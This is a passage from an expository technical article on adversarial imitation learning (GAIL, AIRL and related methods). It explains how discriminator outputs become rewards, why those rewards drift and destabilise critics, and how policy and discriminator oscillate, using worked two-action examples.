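# Instability of adversarially learned rewards in imitation and inverse reinforcement learning

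## How a discriminator becomes a reward

Imitation learning is machine learning in which a program learns a skill from recorded examples of behaviour. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) call the source of these recordings the "expert", whether it is a person or another program. Adversarial imitation learning methods train a learner alongside a discriminator, a classifier that tries to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's. The learner receives a high reward wherever the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the expert's. Because both keep training, the same act can earn very different rewards early and late in a run. How the discriminator's output is converted into a reward helps explain why this training sometimes oscillates or stalls.

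### Demonstrations without a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program to act, using a given reward function. At each time step the environment is in some state $s$ (for a walking robot, its joint angles and speeds). The learner picks an action $a$ (the torques at the joints), the environment moves to a new state, and the reward function $r(s,a)$ scores the step. A policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. Many algorithms also train a critic, a second network that estimates the future reward from a given state and action.

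The reward for chess is easy to write down, since it can be one point for a win, but for many other tasks nobody knows how to write one. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) gives "socially acceptable" behaviour as an example, and notes that a naively written reward can produce behaviour its designer never intended. A person can often demonstrate such a task with little effort, so demonstrations are available even though a reward is not.

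Behavioural cloning is the obvious approach to try first. It treats the demonstrations as labelled data and trains the policy to predict the expert's action from the state. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) observed in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a policy's actions determine which states it meets next, which breaks supervised learning's assumption of independent samples. A small mistake takes the policy to a state the expert never visited. It has no data there, so it makes a larger mistake, and the errors compound.

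Inverse reinforcement learning goes at the problem from the other end. It looks for a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour, and then trains a policy on that reward. In the version that Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, took as their starting point, with their costs rewritten as rewards, the search is

$$\max_r \;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r(s,a)] \;-\; \max_{\pi}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(s,a)] + H(\pi)\Big),$$

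where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. In words: find the reward under which the expert beats every other policy by the widest margin. Whole trajectories count here, so compounding error is much less of a worry. But look at the second term. The inner maximisation is a complete reinforcement learning problem, and the search has to solve it again for every candidate reward.

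Ho and Ermon found a way round this by asking what such a procedure achieves in the end. Their answer uses the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \Pr(a_t = a,\; s_t = s \mid \pi)\,\gamma^t.$$

No two policies share an occupancy measure. Ho and Ermon proved that if inverse reinforcement learning can choose any reward function, with no penalty for complexity, then the policy learned from the resulting reward has exactly the expert's occupancy measure $\rho_E$. The reward serves only to enforce this match, as a Lagrange multiplier. Someone who needs only the policy can therefore aim for the match directly.

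In practice, though, exact matching is unworkable. A finite set of demonstrations leaves most state-action pairs unvisited, and a policy that matched the data exactly would have to avoid all of them. A classifier can provide a softer measure, estimated from samples, of how far apart $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_E$ are. The better it can separate the two sets of samples, the further apart the distributions must be.

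### The GAIL objective and one round of training

The idea of using a classifier in this way comes from *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), in which a generator network produces synthetic data and a discriminator network tries to tell them from real data. Ho and Ermon put a policy in the generator's place and the expert's state-action pairs in the place of the real data. They named the result generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL. Let $D(s,a)$ be the probability, according to the discriminator, that a pair came from the expert. Then GAIL's objective is

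$$\min_\pi \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1 - D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi).$$

The first two terms are the usual score for a binary classifier, which is high when the classifier labels both sets of samples correctly. The discriminator's updates push this score up and the policy's updates push it down. The last term rewards randomness in the policy, with weight $\lambda$. Ho and Ermon set $\lambda$ to zero on all but one task in their experiments.

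Nobody solves this min-max problem outright. The algorithm takes small steps in turn, and a single round goes like this:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. Update the discriminator on a mixture of expert pairs, labelled 1, and policy pairs, labelled 0. In Ho and Ermon's version this is one gradient step.
3. Pass the policy's pairs through the updated discriminator and convert each value of $D$ into a reward.
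4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning, exactly as if the environment had issued those rewards.

The next round then begins with fresh samples from the new policy. No round requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem, so the method needs less computation than the older ones. For the fourth step, Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation, an algorithm that caps how far the policy can move in one update. They wanted the cap because the gradient estimates are noisy. Many later versions keep old samples in a replay buffer and train both networks on them, so the critic also has to learn from the discriminator's rewards.

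The discriminator affects the policy only through the score it gives each action. In a generative adversarial network for images, the gradient passes from the discriminator directly into the generator. Here, the environment sits between the discriminator and the policy, and the algorithm does not differentiate through it. If the scores are bad, the policy therefore has no other signal to learn from.

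The method still often works well. Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks with demonstrations from a policy trained on the true reward, keeping only about 50 state-action pairs from each demonstration. On the harder physics tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the hardest, a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size tested, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60%. Cloning needed less data than GAIL on one task, a simple reaching arm. GAIL needed few demonstrations, but it used about as many environment steps as ordinary reinforcement learning had needed to train the expert.

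Later versions of this loop are now used for legged and humanoid robots, and researchers have also tried it on language models. In *ADP*, for example, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a walking policy for a 29-joint humanoid on a weighted sum of a task reward, regularisation terms and a discriminator's reward. Their discriminator compares short windows of the robot's momentum and contact forces with those from computed reference motions.

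### What an ideal discriminator computes

Suppose the policy holds still for a while and the discriminator trains to perfection, with unlimited samples, equal numbers from each side, and enough flexibility to set $D$ separately for every state-action pair. The best value of $D$ then takes a few lines to work out. A single pair $(s,a)$ contributes

$$\rho_E \log D + \rho_\pi \log(1-D)$$

to the objective. Setting the derivative with respect to $D$ to zero gives

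$$\frac{\rho_E}{D} - \frac{\rho_\pi}{1-D} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad D^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)}.$$

The result goes back to *Generative Adversarial Networks*, and Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, derive it for the imitation setting. It becomes more telling on the logit scale. The logit of a probability is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, and it is also the raw number that a classifier network produces before the final squashing into the range from 0 to 1. Since $D^*/(1-D^*) = \rho_E/\rho_\pi$,

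$$\log D^*(s,a) - \log(1-D^*(s,a)) = \log\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)}.$$

When the discriminator is trained on equal numbers of expert and policy samples, its ideal logit is the log of the density ratio, the expert's occupancy of a state-action pair divided by the policy's. With twice as many expert samples as policy samples, every logit would be higher by $\log 2$. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021), a large experimental study, used equal numbers of expert and policy samples in every discriminator batch.

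The density ratio measures how much more often the expert visits a state-action pair than the current policy does, not how good the action is. A pair that makes up 1% of the expert's visits and 0.1% of the policy's has a ratio of 10 and a log ratio of about 2.3. A pair that makes up 90% of the expert's visits and 95% of the policy's has a log ratio of about −0.05, even though it is most of what the expert does.

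### Two reward formulas

To get from $D$ to a reward, GAIL reads it off the objective. The policy influences only the term with $\log(1-D)$ in it (leaving entropy aside) and has to make that term small, so its reward is

$$r_{\text{GAIL}}(s,a) = -\log(1-D(s,a)).$$

With an ideal discriminator this equals $\log(1 + \rho_E/\rho_\pi)$, which is never negative.

Fu, Luo and Levine proposed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, which uses the logit itself:

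$$r_{\text{AIRL}}(s,a) = \log D(s,a) - \log(1-D(s,a)).$$

With an ideal discriminator, this reward is the log of the expert's density divided by the policy's. It is positive where the policy does something less often than the expert, negative where the policy does it more often, and zero where the two match.

AIRL also gives the discriminator a particular form, $D = e^{f}/(e^{f} + \pi(a|s))$, where $f$ is a trainable function and the policy's own action probability appears directly. Substituting this into the formula above gives the reward $f(s,a) - \log\pi(a|s)$, a learned reward plus a bonus for randomness. Fu and colleagues split $f$ further into a reward and a shaping term, hoping to extract a reward that still works when the environment changes. People often use the AIRL reward formula without the rest of the method, and Orsini and colleagues made the two separate settings in their software.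 Below, "AIRL reward" means only the formula.

Each formula corresponds to a different notion of distance between the policy and the expert. For AIRL this is quick to see. The policy's average reward, taken over its own visits, is

$$\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\log\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)} = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi \,\|\, \rho_E),$$

with both occupancy measures scaled to sum to 1. This is minus the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, as *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) set out in a comparison of several imitation methods. For GAIL, substitute $D^*$ into the objective. Up to a constant, the result is $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_E\|m) + \mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\|m)$, where $m$ is the average of the two occupancy measures. That is twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence by the usual definition. (Ho and Ermon leave out the customary factor of one half, which changes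 nothing about the best policy.)

These correspondences hold only if the discriminator is ideal and the episodes are of equal length. Even then, with $D$ held fixed, the reward gives the correct slope of the divergence only at the current policy. It can therefore guide a small policy update, but the policy that maximizes this fixed reward is not guaranteed to resemble the expert.

Reverse KL also becomes infinite if the policy ever visits a pair that the expert never visits, whereas the Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed $\log 2$. Whether this matters in practice seems to depend on the demonstrations. Fu and colleagues compared AIRL with GAIL on four simulated tasks and found that they performed similarly. GAIL scored higher on a four-legged "ant" (1,359 to 1,239), and AIRL scored higher on a running "half-cheetah" (1,840 to 1,643). Orsini and colleagues, with a far larger set of runs,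 found that the AIRL reward worked best with demonstrations from trained policies and the GAIL reward worked best with those recorded from people. They suspect that the bounded divergence helps when the learner cannot reproduce the human behaviour exactly. This is a reasonable guess, but they had human data for only two environments.

### A worked case

In an example environment with one state and two actions, A and B, the expert chooses A 70% of the time and a new policy chooses each action half the time. Because there is only one state, the occupancy measures reduce to these action probabilities, and an ideal discriminator gives the following values.

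| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's probability | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Policy's probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Density ratio | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| $D$ | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| AIRL reward | 0.34 | −0.51 |
| GAIL reward | 0.88 | 0.47 |

For action A, $D = 0.7/(0.7+0.5) \approx 0.58$, and the AIRL reward is $\log 1.4 \approx 0.34$. For action B, $D = 0.3/(0.3+0.5) \approx 0.38$, and the reward is $\log 0.6 \approx -0.51$. The policy's average AIRL reward is about −0.09, which is the negative of the reverse KL divergence. A's reward is above that average and B's is below it, so the policy update makes A more likely, which is correct because the expert prefers A.

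The GAIL reward ranks the actions in the same order, but the gap between them is 0.41 instead of 0.85. It also gives a reward of 0.47 to action B, which the policy already overuses. This is harmless here because the update depends on the actions' relative rewards. It can do harm in tasks where an episode may end early, because a reward that is always positive rewards the learner simply for continuing.

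### Papers disagree about D

Here $D$ is the probability that a sample came from the expert. Ho and Ermon's paper instead defines $D$ as the probability that the sample came from the policy, and its algorithm treats $\log D$ as a cost for the policy to minimise. Replacing their $D$ with $1-D$ and flipping the sign gives the reward $-\log(1-D)$, as above.

*Braxlines* (2021), a toolkit for training simulated robots, defines the GAIL reward as $\log D$, with $D$ as the probability of the target behaviour. In the worked case, that formula gives −0.54 for A and −0.98 for B. The ranking is the same, but every reward is now negative, so where episodes can end early, the learner gains by ending them. Orsini and colleagues list $\log D$ as a separate option that they had not come across in earlier papers, and Chirra and colleagues call it "GAIL-heuristic". Two papers that report results for "GAIL"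 may therefore have used different rewards.

The background section of Fu and colleagues' AIRL paper gives the reward for an earlier, trajectory-level method as $\log(1-D) - \log D$, which has the opposite sign from the reward in their own algorithm. The algorithm's sign is correct, because with their discriminator the background section's version would push the policy away from the expert.

In some robotics work, $D$ is a score rather than a probability. Lee and colleagues train the discriminator by least squares to output +1 on reference motion and −1 on the policy's motion. Ignoring the extra penalty in their loss, the ideal output is $(\rho_E - \rho_\pi)/(\rho_E + \rho_\pi)$, or $2D^*-1$ in the notation used here. In the worked case, this is about 0.17 for A and −0.25 for B. The density ratio can still be recovered from these scores, but putting them directly into the GAIL or AIRL formula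 gives meaningless rewards.

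## Why the reward changes at every step

In the worked case, action A earned the higher reward because the expert chose it 70% of the time and the policy only 50%. Suppose the next policy update overshoots, and the policy now chooses A 90% of the time and B 10%. An ideal discriminator then gives A an AIRL reward of $\log(0.7/0.9) \approx -0.25$ and B a reward of $\log(0.3/0.1) \approx 1.10$, so B now earns the higher reward. This reversal comes entirely from the change in the policy, since the expert and the environment stayed the same and the discriminator was ideal both times.

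### Three causes of movement

That flip comes entirely from the density ratio. The ideal AIRL reward is $\log\rho_E(s,a) - \log\rho_\pi(s,a)$. The expert's term is fixed, but the policy's term changes whenever the policy does, which lowers the reward for whatever the policy has started doing more often.

Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, plotted this kind of movement for a small navigation task, in which the expert reaches its target through an L-shaped maze. They picked one position and mapped the reward for every position reachable from it, at several points in training. The adversarial reward kept changing, because the discriminator lowered its scores wherever the policy currently went. (Their own method, NEAR, learns its reward before the policy starts training, and its map stayed the same.)

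The reward formula determines how much of the movement reaches the policy. Chirra and colleagues treat estimating the density ratio and converting it into a reward as separate stages. The AIRL reward is the logit $\ell$ itself, so it changes by the same amount as the logit. The GAIL reward is $\log(1+e^{\ell})$, which changes by less because its slope with respect to $\ell$ is $D$, which is always below 1. When the policy goes from 50% to 90% A, B's AIRL reward rises by 1.61 and its GAIL reward by 0.92.

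A real discriminator also lags behind the policy. In Ho and Ermon's version, it takes one gradient step per round, so its output still partly reflects older policies. If the discriminator for the 50/50 policy is still in use when the policy has reached 90/10, A keeps its reward of 0.34 and B keeps its −0.51, so the policy continues to move away from the expert. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) also alternate the updates when they train language models, but they give the discriminator a head start of 250 steps.

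Lag does the most damage when the policy reaches new states. Diwan and colleagues point out that a discriminator learns to separate the expert's samples from the policy's, and that its training does not constrain its output anywhere else. A policy that has just changed may visit states outside both sets, where the discriminator's scores are close to arbitrary.

Finally, the estimate is noisy because each discriminator update uses only a batch of samples. Suppose a discriminator knows the expert's probabilities exactly and estimates the policy's from 100 samples. With the policy at 90/10, action B appears about 10 times, give or take 3. Its reward is 0.84 if it appears 13 times and 1.46 if it appears 7 times. A's reward barely differs between the same two batches, at −0.22 and −0.28. The noise is therefore worst for actions the policy rarely takes, including any expert actions it hasn't yet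 learned.

More discriminator training reduces the lag, and larger batches reduce the noise. The change in the density ratio cannot be eliminated, because the method would not work without it.

### A moving reward can serve a fixed objective

One might think that a moving reward means a moving goal, and that the policy is chasing something it can never catch. With an ideal discriminator this is wrong. The AIRL reward serves to reduce the reverse KL divergence, which is a fixed function of the policy. Writing this divergence as $L$ and differentiating with respect to a single entry $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ gives

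$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \rho_\pi(s,a)} = \log\frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)} + 1 = 1 - r_{\text{AIRL}}(s,a).$$

The reward is therefore minus the gradient of the objective, up to a constant. The constant has no effect because the occupancies sum to 1, so the policy can raise one only by lowering others. A gradient changes from point to point even when the function is fixed, just as the slope of a valley changes on the way down and reverses on the far side.

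The GAIL reward works in the same way. Differentiating its Jensen–Shannon objective gives $\log 2 + \log(1-D^*)$, which is the negative of the GAIL reward, plus a constant. Ho and Ermon describe the discriminator as a "local cost function", and it is local in the literal sense that it is valid near the current policy.

How near can be made precise. Take the AIRL reward $r$ at the current policy $\pi$, freeze it, and let $\pi'$ be any other policy. Splitting one logarithm into two gives an exact identity:

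$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_{\pi'}\,\|\,\rho_E) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_{\pi'}}[r] + \mathrm{KL}(\rho_{\pi'}\,\|\,\rho_\pi).$$

Imitation is supposed to reduce the left side. A learner that maximises the frozen reward optimises the first term on the right but ignores the second, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. For small steps this term shrinks with the square of the step, so ignoring it is harmless, but for large steps it can outweigh the entire gain in reward.

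The worked case shows both outcomes. Each row gives the ideal rewards for one policy and its divergence from the expert.

| Policy's probability of A | AIRL reward for A | AIRL reward for B | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.34 | −0.51 | 0.087 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | −0.29 | 0.023 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.25 | 1.10 | 0.116 |
| 1.0 | −0.36 | infinite | 0.357 |

A modest step from 50% to 60% removes about three quarters of the divergence. The step to 90% leaves the policy further from the expert than when it began, though by the frozen reward it looks like a great success: the average reward goes from −0.09 to 0.25. Maximising the frozen reward completely gives a policy that always picks A, with four times the original divergence. B's reward is then infinite, so another complete maximisation would produce a policy that always picks B, with a divergence of 1.20. (Cycling of this sort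 is the subject of the next section.)

Ho and Ermon capped the policy's step because their gradient estimates were noisy. The large steps in the table fail even without noise, which gives a second reason for the cap.

The argument depends on the reward being a gradient. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* introduced FAIRL, which uses the reward $-\ell e^{\ell}$. Averaged over the policy's visits, this reward equals minus the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_E\|\rho_\pi)$. But the gradient of that divergence is $-e^{\ell}$, so the reward that reduces it is $e^{\ell}$. At the 50/50 policy, $e^{\ell}$ gives A a reward of 1.4 and B a reward of 0.6, which favours A. FAIRL instead gives A −0.47 and B 0.31, so even a tiny step with an ideal discriminator moves the policy away from the expert. The AIRL and GAIL formulas therefore serve a fixed objective,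 but not every adversarial reward does.

### Why no single reward would do

In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) study a more general class of tasks, where the objective can be any convex function of the occupancy measure. Imitation is one of their examples. They show that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can solve such a task if a second algorithm keeps supplying it with new rewards, such as the objective's negative gradient. They also prove that in some of these tasks no fixed reward has the same optimal policies as the objective.

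Their proof uses the fact that any fixed reward has an optimal policy that is deterministic, while a convex objective may reach its minimum only at a policy that randomizes. In the worked case, if the two rewards differ, the best policy always picks whichever option has the higher reward. If they are equal, every policy is equally good. No pair of rewards therefore makes the expert's 70/30 split the only optimal policy.

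An entropy bonus avoids this problem. If A has a fixed reward of $\log 0.7$ and B has a fixed reward of $\log 0.3$, the expected reward plus the policy's entropy is highest at exactly 70/30. But the entropy is the average of $-\log\pi$, which changes with the policy, so the total still contains a changing term. That term now comes from the bonus instead of the discriminator.

Zahavy and colleagues also show that, if both algorithms are good enough, the gap to the best achievable objective shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ rounds. This guarantee has two limitations for adversarial imitation. It requires bounded rewards, but a log density ratio becomes infinite for any expert action the policy never takes. It also applies only to the average of all the policies produced during training, which may be much better than the last one.

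### Where the premises fail

*A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* states that alternating training ends in a perfect match with the expert, provided the discriminator is optimal at every iteration. The table also lists small policy steps as a requirement. The result further assumes that the discriminator's samples come from the current policy. Working systems violate all three conditions to some degree.

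An imperfect discriminator adds error to the policy gradient, and this error becomes larger relative to the gradient as the policy approaches the expert. When the policy chooses A 69% of the time and B 31%, the ideal AIRL rewards are only 0.01 for A and −0.03 for B, because the policy already nearly matches the expert. An estimate of B's reward from 100 samples is off by about 0.15, several times the reward itself. A policy close to the expert may therefore keep fluctuating around it, even though nothing is wrong with the objective.

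Step size depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm. Many later imitation methods replaced trust region policy optimisation with algorithms that learn from a replay buffer and don't explicitly limit the step size.

The buffer also undermines the premise that the discriminator trains on fresh samples from the current policy. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (DAC) to reduce interaction with the environment, since GAIL could need as many as 25 million steps on standard simulated tasks. DAC cut this by an average factor of 10. It trains the discriminator on transitions from the buffer, which come from a mixture of all the policies so far. In principle, one can correct for this by weighting each sample by how much more likely it is under the current policy than under the mixture. They omitted the weights because such ratios are hard to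 estimate and can make the updates very noisy, and reported that the method worked well without them.

In the worked case, suppose half the buffer comes from the 50/50 policy and half from the 90/10 policy. The buffer then contains 70% A and 30% B, the same as the expert data. An ideal discriminator cannot distinguish the two, so the AIRL reward is zero for both actions and nothing corrects the current policy, which stays at 90/10.

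DAC computes its reward for the mixture of past policies but then uses only the latest policy. Chang, Huang and colleagues (2024) criticise it on these grounds in *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* and say that it does not guarantee successful imitation. Their alternative trains the mixture itself. It keeps every policy, gives each new one a small weight $\alpha$ and multiplies the older weights by $1-\alpha$. It draws one policy at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. This fits the guarantee from Zahavy and colleagues, where the reward may come from the gradient at the average of past policies because the method also returns that average. In the worked case, flipping a coin between the 50/50 and 90/10 policies would match the expert.

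Chang and colleagues' method outperformed DAC on simulated control tasks with either state measurements or images as input. Its discriminator loss also differs from DAC's, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the weighting.

*Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019) offers another fix, mixing replayed samples into both the expert's and the policy's sides of the comparison. If both sides contain the same share of the same old data, they match only when the policy matches the expert, so the expert remains the best solution. The method used a share of only 0.1.

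### What movement does to a critic

Most methods with a replay buffer train the policy on a critic's predictions, rather than directly on the reward as assumed so far. The critic has to keep adjusting as the discriminator changes the reward.

In theory, a changing reward need not be a serious obstacle. Zahavy and colleagues proved that UCRL2, an algorithm for small environments, can handle any sequence of known, bounded rewards, and they conjectured that other algorithms can too. But UCRL2 computes each new policy from the current reward, so earlier rewards don't affect it, whereas a neural critic's estimates of future reward are all learned from earlier versions of the discriminator.

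The clearest account of the damage comes from Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. A critic $Q$ learns by comparing its prediction with a Bellman target, the immediate reward plus the discounted prediction for the next step. Neither part is exact. Let $\delta_D$ be the error in the learned reward and $\delta_Q$ the error in the critic's own fit. Then

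$$Q(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) - \delta_D(s_t,a_t) - \delta_Q(s_t,a_t) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})].$$

Substituting the equation into itself, over and over, turns this into a sum along the whole future:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k\big(r - \delta_D - \delta_Q\big)(s_{t+k},a_{t+k})\Big].$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning already has the $\delta_Q$ terms. Adversarial imitation adds a $\delta_D$ at every step, and the discount factor determines how much these errors accumulate. A constant reward error of 0.1 becomes an error of 1 in the critic when $\gamma = 0.9$, and an error of 10 when $\gamma = 0.99$. Errors that are independent from step to step partly cancel. If each has a standard deviation of 0.1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, their discounted sum has a standard deviation of about 0.7. Neighbouring states get their rewards from the same network, so real errors probably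 fall between these two cases.

The target also moves, and Blondé and colleagues distinguish two causes. The first is present in any method of this kind: the target contains the critic's own prediction, which changes with every update. The second is the learned reward. Even a reward change that should not matter can require the critic to make large corrections. If every reward rises by 0.3 in an endless task, no action becomes better or worse relative to another, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ every correct value rises by 30, and the critic's predictions have to rise by the same amount.

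When training uses a replay buffer, the discriminator and the critic draw separate batches from it, so the critic may train on a different mixture of old policies from the one used to fit its reward. According to Blondé and colleagues, replay can either increase or reduce drift. Successive buffers overlap heavily, so the data as a whole changes more slowly than the policy. Individual batches can still differ a lot, though larger batches reduce this variation.

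Blondé and colleagues tried two ways of rescaling returns so that the critic trains on values of a similar size, and neither improved on the unmodified method. One normalises returns using running statistics, and the other, POP-ART, rescales the critic's targets and adjusts its last layer to match. Both did significantly worse within the time allowed on Hopper and Walker2d, which simulate a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker.

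They attribute the harm to stale statistics. Early in training the policy and reward change fast, so the critic has to adapt quickly and should not rely on outdated rewards. Their base method, like DAC, helps by recomputing the reward of every replayed transition with the latest discriminator. Running statistics reintroduce the old rewards because they summarise returns computed with earlier discriminators. This explanation seems plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. A more direct test would be to shorten the memory of the statistics and see whether the harm goes away.

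Theoretical work on drifting rewards usually assumes a limit on how much the reward can change over time. Blondé and colleagues instead limit how sharply it can vary between neighbouring inputs, an approach associated with gradient penalties.

### Rewards for a policy that has stopped changing

Freezing the policy removes one cause of the changing reward. The density ratio is then fixed, so an ideal discriminator would always give the same reward for a given state and action. Diwan and colleagues ran this experiment on adversarial motion priors (AMP), an adversarial method that scores a character's movements without using its actions as input. They trained a simulated humanoid to walk, froze the policy after 2, 5 or 10 million samples, and kept training the discriminator. They then plotted the frozen policy's rewards over several independent rollouts.

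The rewards still varied widely. Their range also differed greatly between the three stopping points, and their variance was smaller when the policy had trained for longer. Diwan and colleagues had predicted this decline, reasoning that the discriminator less often scores movements far from its training data as the policy's movements come to overlap with the expert's.

This is good evidence that a changing policy is not the only source of unstable rewards, but it does not isolate the discriminator's noise. Different rollouts visit different states, and even a fixed discriminator would score those differently. Some of the change in reward may also come from the discriminator still adjusting to a policy that has stopped changing. A better measurement would score the same set of states repeatedly as the discriminator trained.

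The stopping points are also early, since a full walking run in the same paper takes 60 million samples and even the longest-trained policy had completed only a sixth of it. The rewards may well settle further after that. Blondé and colleagues expect the reward to become steady eventually, but they warn that a steady reward does not mean the policy has matched the expert, because an overfitted discriminator can also settle.

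## Oscillation between policy and discriminator

In the worked case, a policy that fully maximised each new reward would alternate forever between always choosing A and always choosing B. Practical algorithms take smaller steps but can still overshoot. The policy passes the expert's level, the reward reverses a little too late, and the correction carries the policy past that level in the other direction. Oscillation is this overshooting repeated within a single training run.

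### Oscillation and its lookalikes

People often call adversarial imitation unstable without specifying how. For instance, *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) describes GAIL's learning as "highly unstable" on most of the tasks tested, with low final success rates. Several different problems would fit that description.

The same algorithm may finish with very different returns from different random seeds, even if every run improves smoothly. Training can also diverge, with some quantity growing until training breaks down. Wang et al. (2024), in *Exploring Gradient Explosion in Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, argue that this is inevitable in GAIL when the policy is deterministic, because the policy occasionally differs hugely from the expert and the gradients explode. Stochastic policies avoid the problem, and clipping the reward reduces it.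 A run can also converge to the wrong point. The policy and discriminator then stop changing and the return curve is flat, but the policy does not match the expert.

Oscillation, convergence to the wrong point and variation between seeds need different remedies. Slowing the policy's updates may reduce oscillation, but a policy that is converging to the wrong point will only get there later. Running more seeds gives a better estimate of the average run but doesn't improve any individual run.

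Small batches and random environments also make return curves jagged, so a jagged curve does not prove that the policy and discriminator are oscillating.

### Measuring the swings

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, proposed separate measures for several of these problems. To measure stability within a run, they subtract each evaluation's return from the next one's, which removes the upward trend of a policy that is still learning. They then take the interquartile range (the width of the middle half) of these differences in a sliding window. To measure the spread between runs, they smooth each curve to exclude jitter within runs, then take the interquartile range across runs. They also track drawdown, the drop from the highest return so far. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) uses the within-run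 and between-run measures to compare reward functions.

The within-run measure detects fast swings well but slow ones poorly. Suppose the return oscillates 20 points above and below its average. If a full cycle takes 5 evaluations, successive returns differ by up to about 24 points. If a cycle takes 50 evaluations, they differ by at most about 2.5, although the policy still loses about 40 points from peak to trough. Drawdown would detect both oscillations. Chan and colleagues warn that cyclical patterns can make their measures depend on how often the policy is evaluated. Evaluating exactly once per cycle makes an oscillating run look flat.

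Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, used a simpler measure, the average distance between each episode's return and an exponential moving average of the returns. GAIL's scores ranged from 6.4 on Hopper to 10.1 on Ant. Their own method, which updates its policy by weighted behavioural cloning, was steadier on Hopper (3.5) but less steady on Ant (14.8). Slow swings are again hard to detect, because the moving average follows them. The experiments also added noise to the environment, which would make returns vary even if the policy had stopped learning.

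Discriminator scores can be tracked alongside return. *DecompGAIL* (2025), which trains simulated road users, plots the mean and variance of these scores during training and compares the mean with 0.5, the value for a discriminator that cannot distinguish expert behaviour from the policy's. The baseline's scores became more variable as its discriminator took in more neighbouring vehicles, but *DecompGAIL* attributes this to overfitting. A mean near 0.5 is also ambiguous, since a discriminator too weak to find real differences would produce the same value.

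### A model with two actions

A model with one state and two actions, A and B, shows how overshooting arises. The expert chooses each action half the time. The policy chooses A with probability $\tfrac12 + q$ and B with probability $\tfrac12 - q$. The discriminator has one value for each action, and both the policy and the discriminator start close to a perfect match, where $q = 0$ and $D = \tfrac12$.

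Suppose each discriminator value moves uphill on the GAIL objective in very small steps. For action A this gives

$$\frac{dD(A)}{dt} = \frac{1/2}{D(A)} - \frac{1/2+q}{1-D(A)}.$$

Write $D(A) = \tfrac12 + x$. For small $x$ and $q$, the first fraction is roughly $1 - 2x$ and the second roughly $1 + 2q + 2x$, so $x$ changes at the rate $-2q - 4x$. The equation for B is the same with the sign of $q$ reversed. Subtracting one from the other gives an equation for the gap $w = D(A) - D(B)$:

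$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -4q - 4w.$$

The $-4q$ term lowers A's score when the policy overuses A. The $-4w$ damping term brings the two scores back together once the mismatch has gone.

Now add an extra pull on each discriminator value towards $\tfrac12$, with strength $k$. The policy, meanwhile, moves towards whichever action has the higher reward, at a relative speed $\kappa$:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -4q - (4+k)w, \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = \kappa w.$$

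$\kappa$ depends on the reward formula. Near $D = \tfrac12$, the gap between the two actions' rewards is $4w$ for AIRL and $2w$ for GAIL, so at the same learning rate $\kappa$ is twice as large for AIRL.

Solutions to this pair of equations behave like $e^{zt}$, where $z$ satisfies $z^2 + (4+k)z + 4\kappa = 0$, or

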